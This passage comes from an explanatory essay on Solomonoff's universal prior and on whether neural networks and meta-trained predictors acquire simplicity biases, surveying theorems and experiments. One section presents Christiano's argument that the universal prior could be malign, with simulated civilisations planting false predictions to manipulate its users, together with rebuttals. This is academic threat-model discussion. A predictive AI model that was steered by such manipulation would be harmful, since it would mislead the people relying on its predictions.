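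Predicting its own actions can change what an agent does. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects the other player to match its choice with probability p has an expected payoff of 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, and p is 1 against an exact copy. A universal prior tends to raise p because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

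This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists object that choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to cooperate, and that defecting yields a higher reward whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents. In their main convergence theorem, they prove that each agent ends up responding almost optimally to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

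### Could the universal prior be malign?

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the universal prior contain intelligent beings who would try to manipulate whoever uses it. Suppose people use the prior for an important prediction. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, for instance, they want to know what a person in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought. Christiano's argument then runs as follows:

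1. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and in some of these universes civilisations evolve and last for an extremely long time.
2. Such a civilisation may work out that people in other universes make decisions with a universal prior, and may want to influence them.
3. It arranges some conspicuous feature of its own universe to spell out the data those people have seen, followed by a false continuation at the moment that matters.
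4. A program that simulates this universe and reads off the feature then fits all the data so far, and it may be shorter than the program that describes the true source.

The fourth step is less absurd than it looks, because the true program also has to specify where in its universe the data come from. Suppose the laws of physics take 200 bits in both cases. Locating one particular camera on one particular planet takes another 150 bits, while locating a beacon designed to be easy to find and specifying the targeted decision together take 100. With these invented numbers, the manipulative program has 2^50 times the weight of the true one. If the civilisation has only a 1% probability of making the attempt, the manipulative program needs about seven more bits.

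Solomonoff's error bound doesn't rule this out. The honest program is 350 bits long, so the learner's total loss can't exceed 350 bits. Each successful deception adds about 50 bits to that loss when the true outcome appears, so the bound allows seven. One could be enough if the decision is important. And if the false prediction leads an agent to avoid some action, the true outcome of that action never appears, just as with the dogmatic prior.

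In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an online exchange with Christiano, a critic objects that the civilisation can't know which feature of its universe the program reads, because nothing inside a simulated world reveals how the program produces its output. However intelligent the inhabitants are, their guesses can't beat the prior distribution over output rules. Christiano replies that they can write their message in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or patterns of star-sized clumps of matter, without identifying the one true rule. Simple output rules should pick out one of these places more often than they pick out an ordinary camera that nobody built with such rules in mind. Christiano's argument seems stronger, though nobody has calculated the odds.

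Another reply is to accept the conclusion. If the best available prior implies that we probably live in a manipulated simulation, perhaps we should believe it. Cole Wyeth once held roughly this view and explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why he partly gave it up. Solomonoff induction doesn't include the assumption that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior favors a robot's camera no more than the middle of a star as the source of the data, so a hypothesis needs many extra bits to locate the predictor on an inhabited planet. A hypothesis in which someone deliberately targets decision-makers doesn't need most of those bits. But we already know that we are decision-makers, so explaining that fact shouldn't count in a hypothesis's favor.

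Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For manipulation to work, the manipulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have enormous computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators. Each decision that passes without interference is evidence against the manipulators, although this evidence builds up slowly.

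Some commenters on Wyeth's essay suggest that a sound decision theory would remove the threat, since nobody gains by manipulating an agent that refuses to respond. Others answer that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like any other belief about what will happen, and that the agent needs beliefs before it can decide anything.

Whether the ideal predictor is subject to this influence depends on whether civilisations that want it are common among simple universes, and whether a message from them takes fewer bits to locate than the user's own data. The second condition depends heavily on the information available to the reference machine. If the machine has access to a detailed description of our world, as in Ebtekar and colleagues' version, pointing to a particular camera takes few bits and the manipulators lose much of their advantage.

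Computing time matters more for a predictor that someone could run. A limit on running time excludes programs that simulate whole universes, including those that would not manipulate anyone. A manipulative program would have to fit within the limit and still work out what the predictor's user is doing. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that understanding a predictor well enough to control it could take so much less computation than running it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. A malign hypothesis therefore has to predict more efficiently than the search that found it, and nobody has shown that short, fast programs that do this would have goals of their own.

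## Do neural networks favour simple explanations on their own?

Neural networks favour simple functions even before training, at least in the small cases that researchers can measure thoroughly. Nobody designed them to do this. The preference matters for a hyper-rational learner because explicit searches through short programs take far too long, while networks learn useful functions in practical time. Researchers disagree about how close this preference comes to the universal prior, but most of the evidence suggests a much narrower kind of simplicity.

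### From random weights to functions

A modern network often has far more weights than training examples, so it can fit the examples in many different ways. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that a standard image network can memorise random labels for its training photographs, though it then learns nothing that helps it label new ones. The same network generalises well when the labels are real, so its size alone can't explain whether it generalises.

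One explanation starts with the map from weights to functions. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, and many different settings can give the same function. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives each function f a probability P(f), which is the network's implicit prior over functions.

A single artificial neuron already has a very uneven prior. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever

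w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0.

There are sixteen possible functions of two such inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always 0" comes up 27.7% of the time, and so does "always 1". A uniform prior over the sixteen functions would give each one 6.25%. The function "exactly one input is 1" never comes up, because no choice of weights produces it.

The constant functions are common because many different we
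settings produce them. If b is very negative, the output is 0 for almost any w₁ and w₂. Padding gives short programs the same advantage in Solomonoff's construction.

For universal computers, Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 makes this precise. The probability that a random program prints an object and halts is 2^−K, up to a constant factor, where K is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. As *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) explains, one short program is enough to guarantee a high probability, and a high probability suggests that a short program exists. Ordinary networks are not universal computers, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued for a weaker relation that holds for a broad class of computable maps from inputs to outputs:

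P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K is a computable estimate of complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The relation is an upper bound, so complicated outputs can't be common but simple ones can be rare. The same pattern also appears outside neural networks. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) reports it under three measures of complexity in simulations of building blocks that assemble themselves into shapes.

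### Experiments on Boolean functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that the prior of a neural network fits this bound. But they couldn't change the bias towards simplicity much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalised well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary the bias.

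They studied functions with seven inputs and one output, all 0 or 1. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They measured a function's complexity, K(f), by a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. Their network had ten layers of 40 units, and each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped curve, to its result. They sampled 100 million networks, drawing the weights from a bell curve of width σ.

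With σ = 1, the probability of a function was roughly 2^−K(f). As σ increases, a tanh network moves towards a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simplicity weakens. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), includes a proof that the prior becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have no comparable regime, and their preference for simplicity barely changes with σ.

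Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough, because there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has probability 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. With a slightly weaker bias, where each function's probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), the total grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

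An idealised calculation shows how much the balance helps. Suppose the true function has complexity 20 and the learner sees 64 of the 128 outputs. If all levels of complexity are equally probable, the true function has a prior of about 2^−27. Complex functions together have most of the prior, but only about one in 2^64 of them matches all 64 outputs. After the learner sees those outputs, the true function is therefore over a hundred billion times as probable as all the complex functions combined. Under a uniform prior, it is one of 2 × 10^19 equally probable functions that fit. The calculation ignores functions that differ from the truth in only a few places, which match the 64 outputs much more often.

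Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total prior probability at each complexity | nearly flat | rises steeply with complexity |
| Generalisation on simple targets | much better | much worse |
| Functions the network typically learns | simpler than the target | more complex than the target |
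| Generalisation on very complex targets | poor | poor |

They also set a limit on complexity and discarded every learned function above it. Error on new inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target function's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily increased the error of a learner with a uniform prior, but hardly changed the error of the network with σ = 1, because that network rarely learned complex functions anyway.

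The next step was to predict what training would find. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a function after m random examples is roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε)^m,

where ε is the share of all inputs that the function gets wrong. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 0.1% chance of passing 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and compared this prediction with the results of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on a few examples. The prediction captured the main trends for three targets and several amounts of data, and for both values of σ.

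Larger networks showed a similar pattern on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). Adding layers and drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution both made generalisation worse. These networks were too big for the full Bayesian calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is indirect.

Mingard and colleagues offer this bias as the reason large networks generalise at all. They don't claim that it explains why some networks do better than others, and they think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds. Goldblum and colleagues found only a very weak bias in untrained GPT-2 on long strings, which supports that caution.

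### More layers, up to a point

Mathematicians can calculate the prior exactly for some simplified networks. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) replaces neurons with nodes that each compute a random Boolean function of all the nodes below. As the number of layers grows, the distribution of outputs becomes exponentially biased towards simple ones. Fink proves that it approaches algorithmic probability, the distribution in Levin's theorem, before it collapses onto the constants "true" and "false". The bias is therefore greatest at a critical depth, as *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026) shows.

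A machine with two nodes per layer illustrates the collapse. Two different inputs produce different patterns at first, but each random layer has a one in four chance of turning them into the same pattern, and no later layer can separate them again. The chance that they still differ is about 6% after ten layers and 0.3% after twenty, so a deep enough machine will almost certainly give the same output for every input.

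Depth has this effect only in some machines. In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020), random circuits made of AND gates also converge to a single function as they get deeper. But circuits made of gates that output the majority of three inputs converge to a uniform distribution over functions, so they favour no function over any other. A preference for simplicity depends on the components and the starting weights, as the chaotic tanh networks also show.

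### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little after each update. Weights then stay large only where this reduces the network's error. In practice, weight decay almost always improves generalisation. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that small weights correspond to short programs in one type of network.

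The theorem covers looped transformers. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers over and over. Its working memory grows by one symbol per step, so it can simulate any computer. Its weights must have fixed precision, meaning that each is a multiple of some smallest size δ, up to a maximum. Take the sum of the squared weights, and let N(f) be its lowest possible value, in units of δ², among all such networks that compute f. Then

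N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The function must give an answer for every input.

The proof has two halves:

1. A short program can describe a network with small weights. It lists the non-zero weights and where they are. With N of them, each location takes about log₂ N bits, so the program needs roughly N log₂ N bits.
2. A network with small weights can store a program. The proof writes the program into the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large table of weights. Most of the information lies in the positions of the non-zero weights, so each one carries about log₂ K bits. The network reads the program out of the table and runs it.

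For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives 52,000, but the table in the proof would have about 387,000 non-zero entries. The approximation only becomes accurate for far longer programs.

Musat concludes that if weight decay has the right strength during training, the network with the best possible weights (the global optimum) compresses the data asymptotically as well as the single best hypothesis under the universal prior. But the right strength depends on the complexity of the task, which nobody knows beforehand. The theorem also doesn't address whether training ever reaches the global optimum. Even a network that reached it would resemble a learner that relies on one short program, and Hutter showed that such a learner can fail to converge in environments that involve chance.

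The correspondence doesn't extend to random weights. Musat finds that as looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either almost none of them have a small total weight or almost all of them output nothing. In the first case, it is still unknown whether random weights can produce a sensible prior over programs.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Mingard, 2025), studies simpler, discrete networks that correspond one-to-one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), such as "(A and not B) or C". In these networks, the smallest weights that compute a function match its shortest DNF formula, and random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas. Weight decay strengthens this preference and significantly improves generalisation.

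### When many weights do the same job

A second approach measures how much of the space of weights performs nearly as well as the best setting. Suppose a model's behaviour depends only on the product of two weights, and the best value of the product is zero. The model performs best whenever either weight is zero, so a learner doesn't have to fix both weights precisely. The best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point.

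Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this freedom with the learning coefficient λ. The share of weights whose loss is within a small amount e of the best shrinks roughly as e^λ. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so it is 1 for two weights that matter separately. When only the product of the two weights matters, λ falls to 1/2.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this coefficient to Solomonoff's M. For n independent observations from the same source, they prove that

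−log M(data) ≤ (loss of the best weights on the data) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant,

where m is a second quantity that depends on the shape of the set of best weights. For a million observations, the terms in λ and m come to about 20 bits for two separate weights (m = 1) and about 6 bits for the product (m = 2).

The proof uses one program that behaves like a Bayesian learner. The program uses random bits to choose a rough value for the weights, writes an observation drawn from the model with those weights, then refines the choice and continues. Its probability of producing any particular data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability Bayes' rule gives by averaging over all weights. Solomonoff's sum includes this program, so M gives the data at least a fixed fraction of that probability.

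The theorem requires a model that a computer can evaluate and that never gives any outcome a probability near zero, along with Watanabe's technical conditions. It only shows that the universal prior does at least about as well as the Bayesian version of such a model. This holds even for a bad model, so it can't show that networks approximate the universal prior. It also doesn't cover gradient descent. But it gives a precise sense in which a learner needs fewer bits to specify a model when many settings of its weights work equally well.

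### Deep learning as a search for programs

A bolder hypothesis is that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for a program that fits the data. This view is common among researchers at leading AI laboratories, but machine learning as a whole hasn't accepted it. A program here is a procedure built from simple steps that each use only a few inputs. If real problems break down into such steps, a network can solve them without storing an answer for every case.

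The best evidence comes from grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what happens inside one network, a small transformer that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. Much later, over a few thousand training steps, it became almost perfect on those too.

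By then the network was using trigonometry:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It combines the two inputs using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives it the angle for a + b.
3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies. For the right answer every cosine equals 1, and for wrong answers they tend to cancel.

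For example, 100 + 50 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. With the frequencies 14, 35 and 52, the answer 37 scores 3, while 38 scores about −0.6.

The data can't explain the switch, because a table of memorised answers fits the training pairs just as well as this algorithm. Weight decay can explain it, since the algorithm fits the same pairs with smaller weights, and weight decay keeps pushing the weights towards zero after the training errors have gone. The network is small enough to inspect, and it shows the kind of preference that Musat's theorem describes.

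Some larger networks contain similar structures. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image classifier recognises cars. The classifier combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which it builds from detectors for simpler shapes. It reuses its edge detectors for many other objects.

Supporters of the hypothesis admit that complete explanations of this kind are rare, and that the available tools explain only a small part of what happens in large language models. They reply that researchers may be using these tools to study networks at the wrong level. Neuroscientists who examined a games console's chip one transistor at a time couldn't recover the logic of its games, even though the chip was running programs. This comparison shows why evidence for the hypothesis might be missing, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

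Researchers also have not defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. The memorised table and the trigonometric method can give the same answer for every pair, so a program has to be more than the function it computes. Yet one can gradually change the weights from the first solution to the second, with no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. Singular learning theory may help, since it studies weight settings where parts of a network stop affecting its output, but this work is at an early stage.

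The hypothesis also doesn't explain how training finds good programs so quickly. Levin search needs exponentially more time as programs get longer. Gradient descent only uses information from near the current weights, and no theorem explains why this so often leads to a short, general solution.

### Does gradient descent sample from the prior?

A Bayesian learner would consider all possible weights and keep those that fit the data. Gradient descent starts with one set of weights and adjusts it in small steps. If the two find the same functions with about the same frequency, the prior over functions explains most of what training does.

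There is good evidence for this in simple cases. In 2021 Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the probability that training finds a given function with the probability that randomly chosen weights produce it, given that they fit the training data. The two probabilities roughly agreed across several datasets and network designs. Mingard's thesis reports that the agreement holds for very wide networks and breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that training substantially changes their internal representations of the data. Feature learning probably helps explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets, so the agreement is weakest in the cases that matter most.

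Critics object that local search is a different kind of learning. A function can have plenty of prior weight and still be out of reach if no path of gradual improvements leads to it. In the standard example, parity, each input has 50 bits and the label indicates whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. There are 2^50 possible subsets, and elementary algebra usually identifies the right one from fewer than 60 examples, as would a Bayesian learner that gave all the subsets equal weight. But a guess that gets 24 of 25 relevant bits right still agrees with the true labels on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess that gets none right. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which subset is correct.

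A network that has already learned to reason or write code could solve the same problem by doing the algebra. The solutions gradient descent can find therefore depend on what the network learned earlier, which the prior over random weights doesn't capture.

We don't know whether exact Bayesian sampling would be better overall. It would take far too long for networks of practical size, and the good results we have all come from networks trained by gradient descent, so they are only weak evidence about how a true Bayesian version would generalise. The prior seems to be a good first approximation to what training finds in small or very wide networks, but for large models this is a hypothesis.

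### From "simple" to "universal"

The experiments on Boolean functions might suggest that networks have something like Solomonoff's prior built in. The thesis makes this comparison most directly. In many networks, the r-th most probable function has a probability proportional to 1/r, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Solomonoff's prior also follows this law asymptotically. Under Zipf's law, the most probable of the 2^128 Boolean functions has a probability of about 1%, and the top 2^64 together have half of the total. Mingard proves that a prior that falls off more slowly leaves some error on new data, while one that falls off faster fails to fit many functions.

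But Zipf's law describes only how quickly the probabilities fall, so two priors can both follow it even if one ranks first the function that the other ranks last. The ranking determines which problems a prior suits, and networks clearly rank functions differently from the universal prior. Parity is simple under the universal prior because a few lines of code compute it for any number of inputs. The shortest DNF formula for the parity of seven inputs, however, has 64 clauses, one for every combination of inputs with an odd number of 1s, and no function of seven inputs needs more. Parity is therefore about as complex as a function can be for the networks in the thesis, and Mingard treats it as a special case that generalises badly.

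Ordinary networks also can't represent every program, because a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of steps. Musat's looped transformers avoid this limit, but their link with short programs holds only at the global optimum.

On Sterkenburg's view of learning methods, a network's preference for simple functions is one particular bias, and calling it simplicity doesn't make it a substitute for Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn raise a related objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026). The guarantees of classical learning theory require a simple class of models, such as a small family of functions. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, such as its small weights or short description. They argue that no theorem connects this second kind of simplicity to good generalisation,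 so explaining generalisation by "simplicity" leaves a substantial assumption about the data unstated.

Musat derives a bound that seems to answer them, but the explanation depends on a fact about the data, which is that networks find small-weight solutions to many real problems. The bound limits the errors that a looped transformer makes on new data if it has small weights and fits its training data, much as Goldblum and colleagues' bound does for compressed networks. Such bounds hold in any description language chosen before seeing the data, including one in which only absurd functions are short. In that language, they would guarantee nothing about real data.

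Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across the sciences reveals something deep about the structure of nature. This inference is reasonable for the problems on which networks succeed, but we can learn little from it about the problems on which they fail, such as parity, and a learner for almost every domain would have to handle those too.

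## Can a network be trained to have a good prior?

Developers can give a network a prior by choosing what to train it on. If the training sequences come from many tasks, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss follows Bayes' rule, with the task frequencies as its prior. Real networks only approximate this predictor, and their remaining errors can be concentrated in tasks that were rare in training.

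### Training tasks as a prior

Meta-training a predictor means repeating three steps:

1. Draw a task from a list, where task i has frequency wᵢ.
2. Let the task generate a sequence x.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its log loss on x.

Nobody tells the network which task produced the sequence. Across all the tasks, x therefore turns up with probability

ξ(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

This is a Bayesian mixture with task frequencies as the prior. If the network gives x the probability ρ(x), its expected loss is

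Σ ξ(x) log₂(1/ρ(x)) = Σ ξ(x) log₂(1/ξ(x)) + Σ ξ(x) log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)).

The first sum on the right depends only on the tasks, so training can't change it. The second is the network's excess loss. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive z, the second sum is at least (1 − Σρ(x))/ln 2, which can't be negative because the network's probabilities sum to at most 1. The excess loss is zero only if ρ equals ξ, so the best network is the Bayesian mixture. Its prediction for the next symbol is the average of all the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the sequence so far.

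For example, suppose each task is a coin, with rates of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best predictor is then Laplace's rule, which gives tails a probability of 1/12 after ten heads in a row. If half of the training coins instead have heads on both sides, the best predictor gives tails a probability of 1/144. Two networks of the same design, one trained on each set of coins, would make these predictions from the same ten tosses. If tails does come next, the first network's loss is 3.6 bits and the second's is 7.2.

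Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call the trained network an amortised Bayesian predictor. Training does the computationally heavy work of Bayesian updating in advance, so the network then needs only one pass through its layers per symbol. The theory therefore predicts in-context learning.

The result assumes that some setting of the weights represents the mixture and that training finds it. It also makes the choice of training tasks very important. Genewein and colleagues show that if a task had any positive frequency in training, some opening text will make the network assign it a probability close to 1. For example, a sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails shifts much of the probability toward a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. No opening text can do this for a task that had zero frequency. A developer can't learn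 which tasks to include from experience with past tasks, because the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to that kind of learning, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed.

### Networks trained on random programs

If the tasks are all computer programs and shorter ones are more frequent, the best predictor is Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to approximate it. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions in which every string of instructions is a valid program. They generated random programs and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. These limits make the prior computable, and it approaches Solomonoff's as the limits grow.

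Changing the probabilities of the instructions preserves universality if every program keeps a nonzero probability, as with the biased coin in Solomonoff's construction. Grau-Moya and colleagues could therefore sample from a better distribution, which gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested five kinds of network in three sizes each. These included transformers and also LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. They trained each network on 64 million sequences, using separate networks for the random programs and for each of two other data sources.

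The first was a family of random sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits. In one source, for example, the probability might depend only on the last bit if that bit is 0, but on the last two if it is 1. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for this family, so we can check whether a network matches it. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that the theorem describes real training, at least for a prior much narrower than the universal one.

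The second source consisted of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which the networks had to learn all at once. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin. Larger networks had lower regret than smaller ones on all three sources.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictor exactly for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss, calculated from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

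Transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks than one would expect without that training. Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs did better. A predictor that had identified the program behind a sequence would have no trouble continuing it.

### A program generator that adapts to the learner

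A universal prior puts most of its probability on programs that teach a network little. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network, the generator, to choose the programs. Both networks start from random weights. In each round, the generator writes programs, a simulated computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict their output. The generator is then trained by reinforcement learning to choose which programs to write, with a penalty for moving too far from the original random distribution.

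The difficult part was designing the reward. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict doesn't work, because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead calculate how the learner's weights would have to move to predict a given output better, and compare this with how the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered requires almost no movement, and noise requires movement in unrelated directions, so both get little reward. The reward is high when a sequence is still hard but builds on what the learner has recently learned. Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others at small scale.

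The generator soon found programs that random sampling almost never produces. It wrote a program for a geometric sequence by round 256, and programs for Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. None of the 164 million programs sampled from the fixed prior belonged to any of these families.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learners on real data, none of which they had trained on, and compared them with networks trained on two fixed sources.

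| Training data | Text and code | Images, music and speech | Six tasks learned from examples in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs from a fixed prior | slow improvement | slow improvement | little sign of learning |
| Programs from the adaptive generator | steady improvement | best | improvement on all six |
| Artificial grammars | best | less consistent | strong on one, weak on most others |

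With the adaptive generator, the loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power C increased:

loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each dataset. The exponents α were similar to those of networks trained directly on real data of the same kind. In one of the six tasks, the learner had to work out from examples that the answer was the sum of two numbers. After about four examples it got the lower half of the binary digits right, and after eight the upper half too.

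These learners have no access to facts about the world, such as which words exist in English, so their loss levels off at a higher value of E. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose training settings, which leaked a little information about the test data. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and nobody has yet shown that the curve continues at the size of current language models. The comparison with the fixed prior is still informative because both methods could draw on exactly the same programs. A limited learner gained much more from a prior suited to what it could learn next than from one based on program length alone.

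### Rare tasks and imperfect training

No real training run reaches zero excess loss. As Li and Teng showed, a predictor's errors can then be small on average and still large in a particular task. If the excess loss is η bits and the task had frequency w in training, the total squared error in that task is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

If η = 0.01 and w = 2^−20, or about one training sequence in a million, the first term is 20, which an ideal predictor would also have. The second is 0.01 × 2^20, or about 10,000. The task is so rare that neither the training loss nor a benchmark that averages over common tasks would reveal the problem. Training would have to reduce η to about 0.00002 to bring the second term down to the size of the first.

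The outlook is better for a task that belongs to a large family. When performance is averaged over the family, the bound depends on the family's total frequency rather than each member's. If a million rare tasks together make up 1% of training, the two terms are about 7 and 1.

Developers can also raise the frequency of a family of tasks that matters to them. If they fine-tune a network on a mixture of 5% tasks from that family and 95% original tasks, and again reach η = 0.01, the terms for the family are 4.3 and 0.2, however rare its tasks were before. For the original tasks, the two terms total less than 0.1. These values depend on training going as well on the new mixture as it did before, which the theorem assumes.

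Li and Teng consider two other remedies. Developers could sort the tasks into categories and minimise the excess loss of the worst category. Or they could train on a higher power of the loss on each sequence, which penalises very bad predictions more heavily.

Approximation also makes the choice of programming language more important. If program lengths in two languages differ by at most c bits, switching languages adds about c bits to an ideal predictor's loss. For an approximate predictor, switching adds a term of 4^c × η to the bound on average error, which is about 10,000 when c = 10 and η = 0.01. This is only an upper limit, but a limit this large gives no strong guarantee that a network trained on programs in one language will do well on tasks that are simple in another.

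### A prior for language, or a set of mechanisms?

Children learn a language from far less text than language models need. Bayesian models with strong built-in preferences can also learn from a few examples, but they are too slow for realistic text. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to transfer such a model's preferences to a network. They generated many artificial languages, making simpler ones more frequent, and meta-trained an LSTM on them.

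In their method, unlike the one described so far, the network's weights change while it learns each new language. The network starts from a shared set of weights, trains briefly on a few strings from one language, and is tested on other strings. The procedure then adjusts the starting weights so that the same brief training would have worked better. After many languages, the starting weights are well suited to learning the next one.

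The resulting network learned new artificial languages from a few examples, about as well as the Bayesian model. It also learned aspects of English syntax from ordinary text, and did better than a standard network on recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind) and on priming. McCoy and Griffiths concluded that they had distilled a Bayesian prior into the network.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, dispute the explanation that the network absorbed a preference for simplicity. If it had, training it mostly on complicated languages should make it worse at learning from few examples. They built 5,000 artificial languages and varied how often the simple and complicated ones appeared in training. This made no significant difference, and both versions of the network learned new languages much better than a network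 without meta-training.

They then meta-trained each network on a single language. One was the language of strings such as abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc, in which each letter must appear equally often. They shuffled the symbols between rounds so the network couldn't just memorise which letters to expect. Meta-training on one language of this kind helped at least as much as meta-training on all 5,000, even though a network with a prior for a single language would be expected to do badly on any other. Languages that need no counting or similar memory, such as a, aa, aaa and so on, gave little benefit.

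Goodale and colleagues think the networks had learned to count and could reuse this ability on a new language. To test this, they repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar network that can't learn to count in this way. Meta-training didn't help the GRUs at all.

This is strong evidence that the network did not copy the distribution of its training languages. It is weaker evidence about what the network learned instead, because Goodale and colleagues did not examine its internals for a counting mechanism. They tested nine artificial languages, including several where counting helps, and did not test English. Their "complicated" setting also favoured languages of medium complexity, because there is no upper limit to how complicated a language can be. The exchange continued in August 2026 with *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026).

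The finding doesn't contradict the theorem about Bayesian mixtures, which applies only to a network that has fixed weights, adapts through its memory and reaches the lowest possible loss. McCoy and Griffiths' procedure instead produces a starting point for further training. Erin Grant and colleagues showed in 2018 that one can interpret such a starting point as a prior over weights, but nothing guarantees that this prior matches the mix of training tasks. A ready-made counter is still an inductive bias, because it makes some generalisations easier to reach than others, but it isn't the bias one would infer from the list of training languages. A developer who wants a network to learn quickly by further training may therefore do better to consider which abilities the network must acquire to do the tasks than how often each task appears.

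### Priors from realistic tasks

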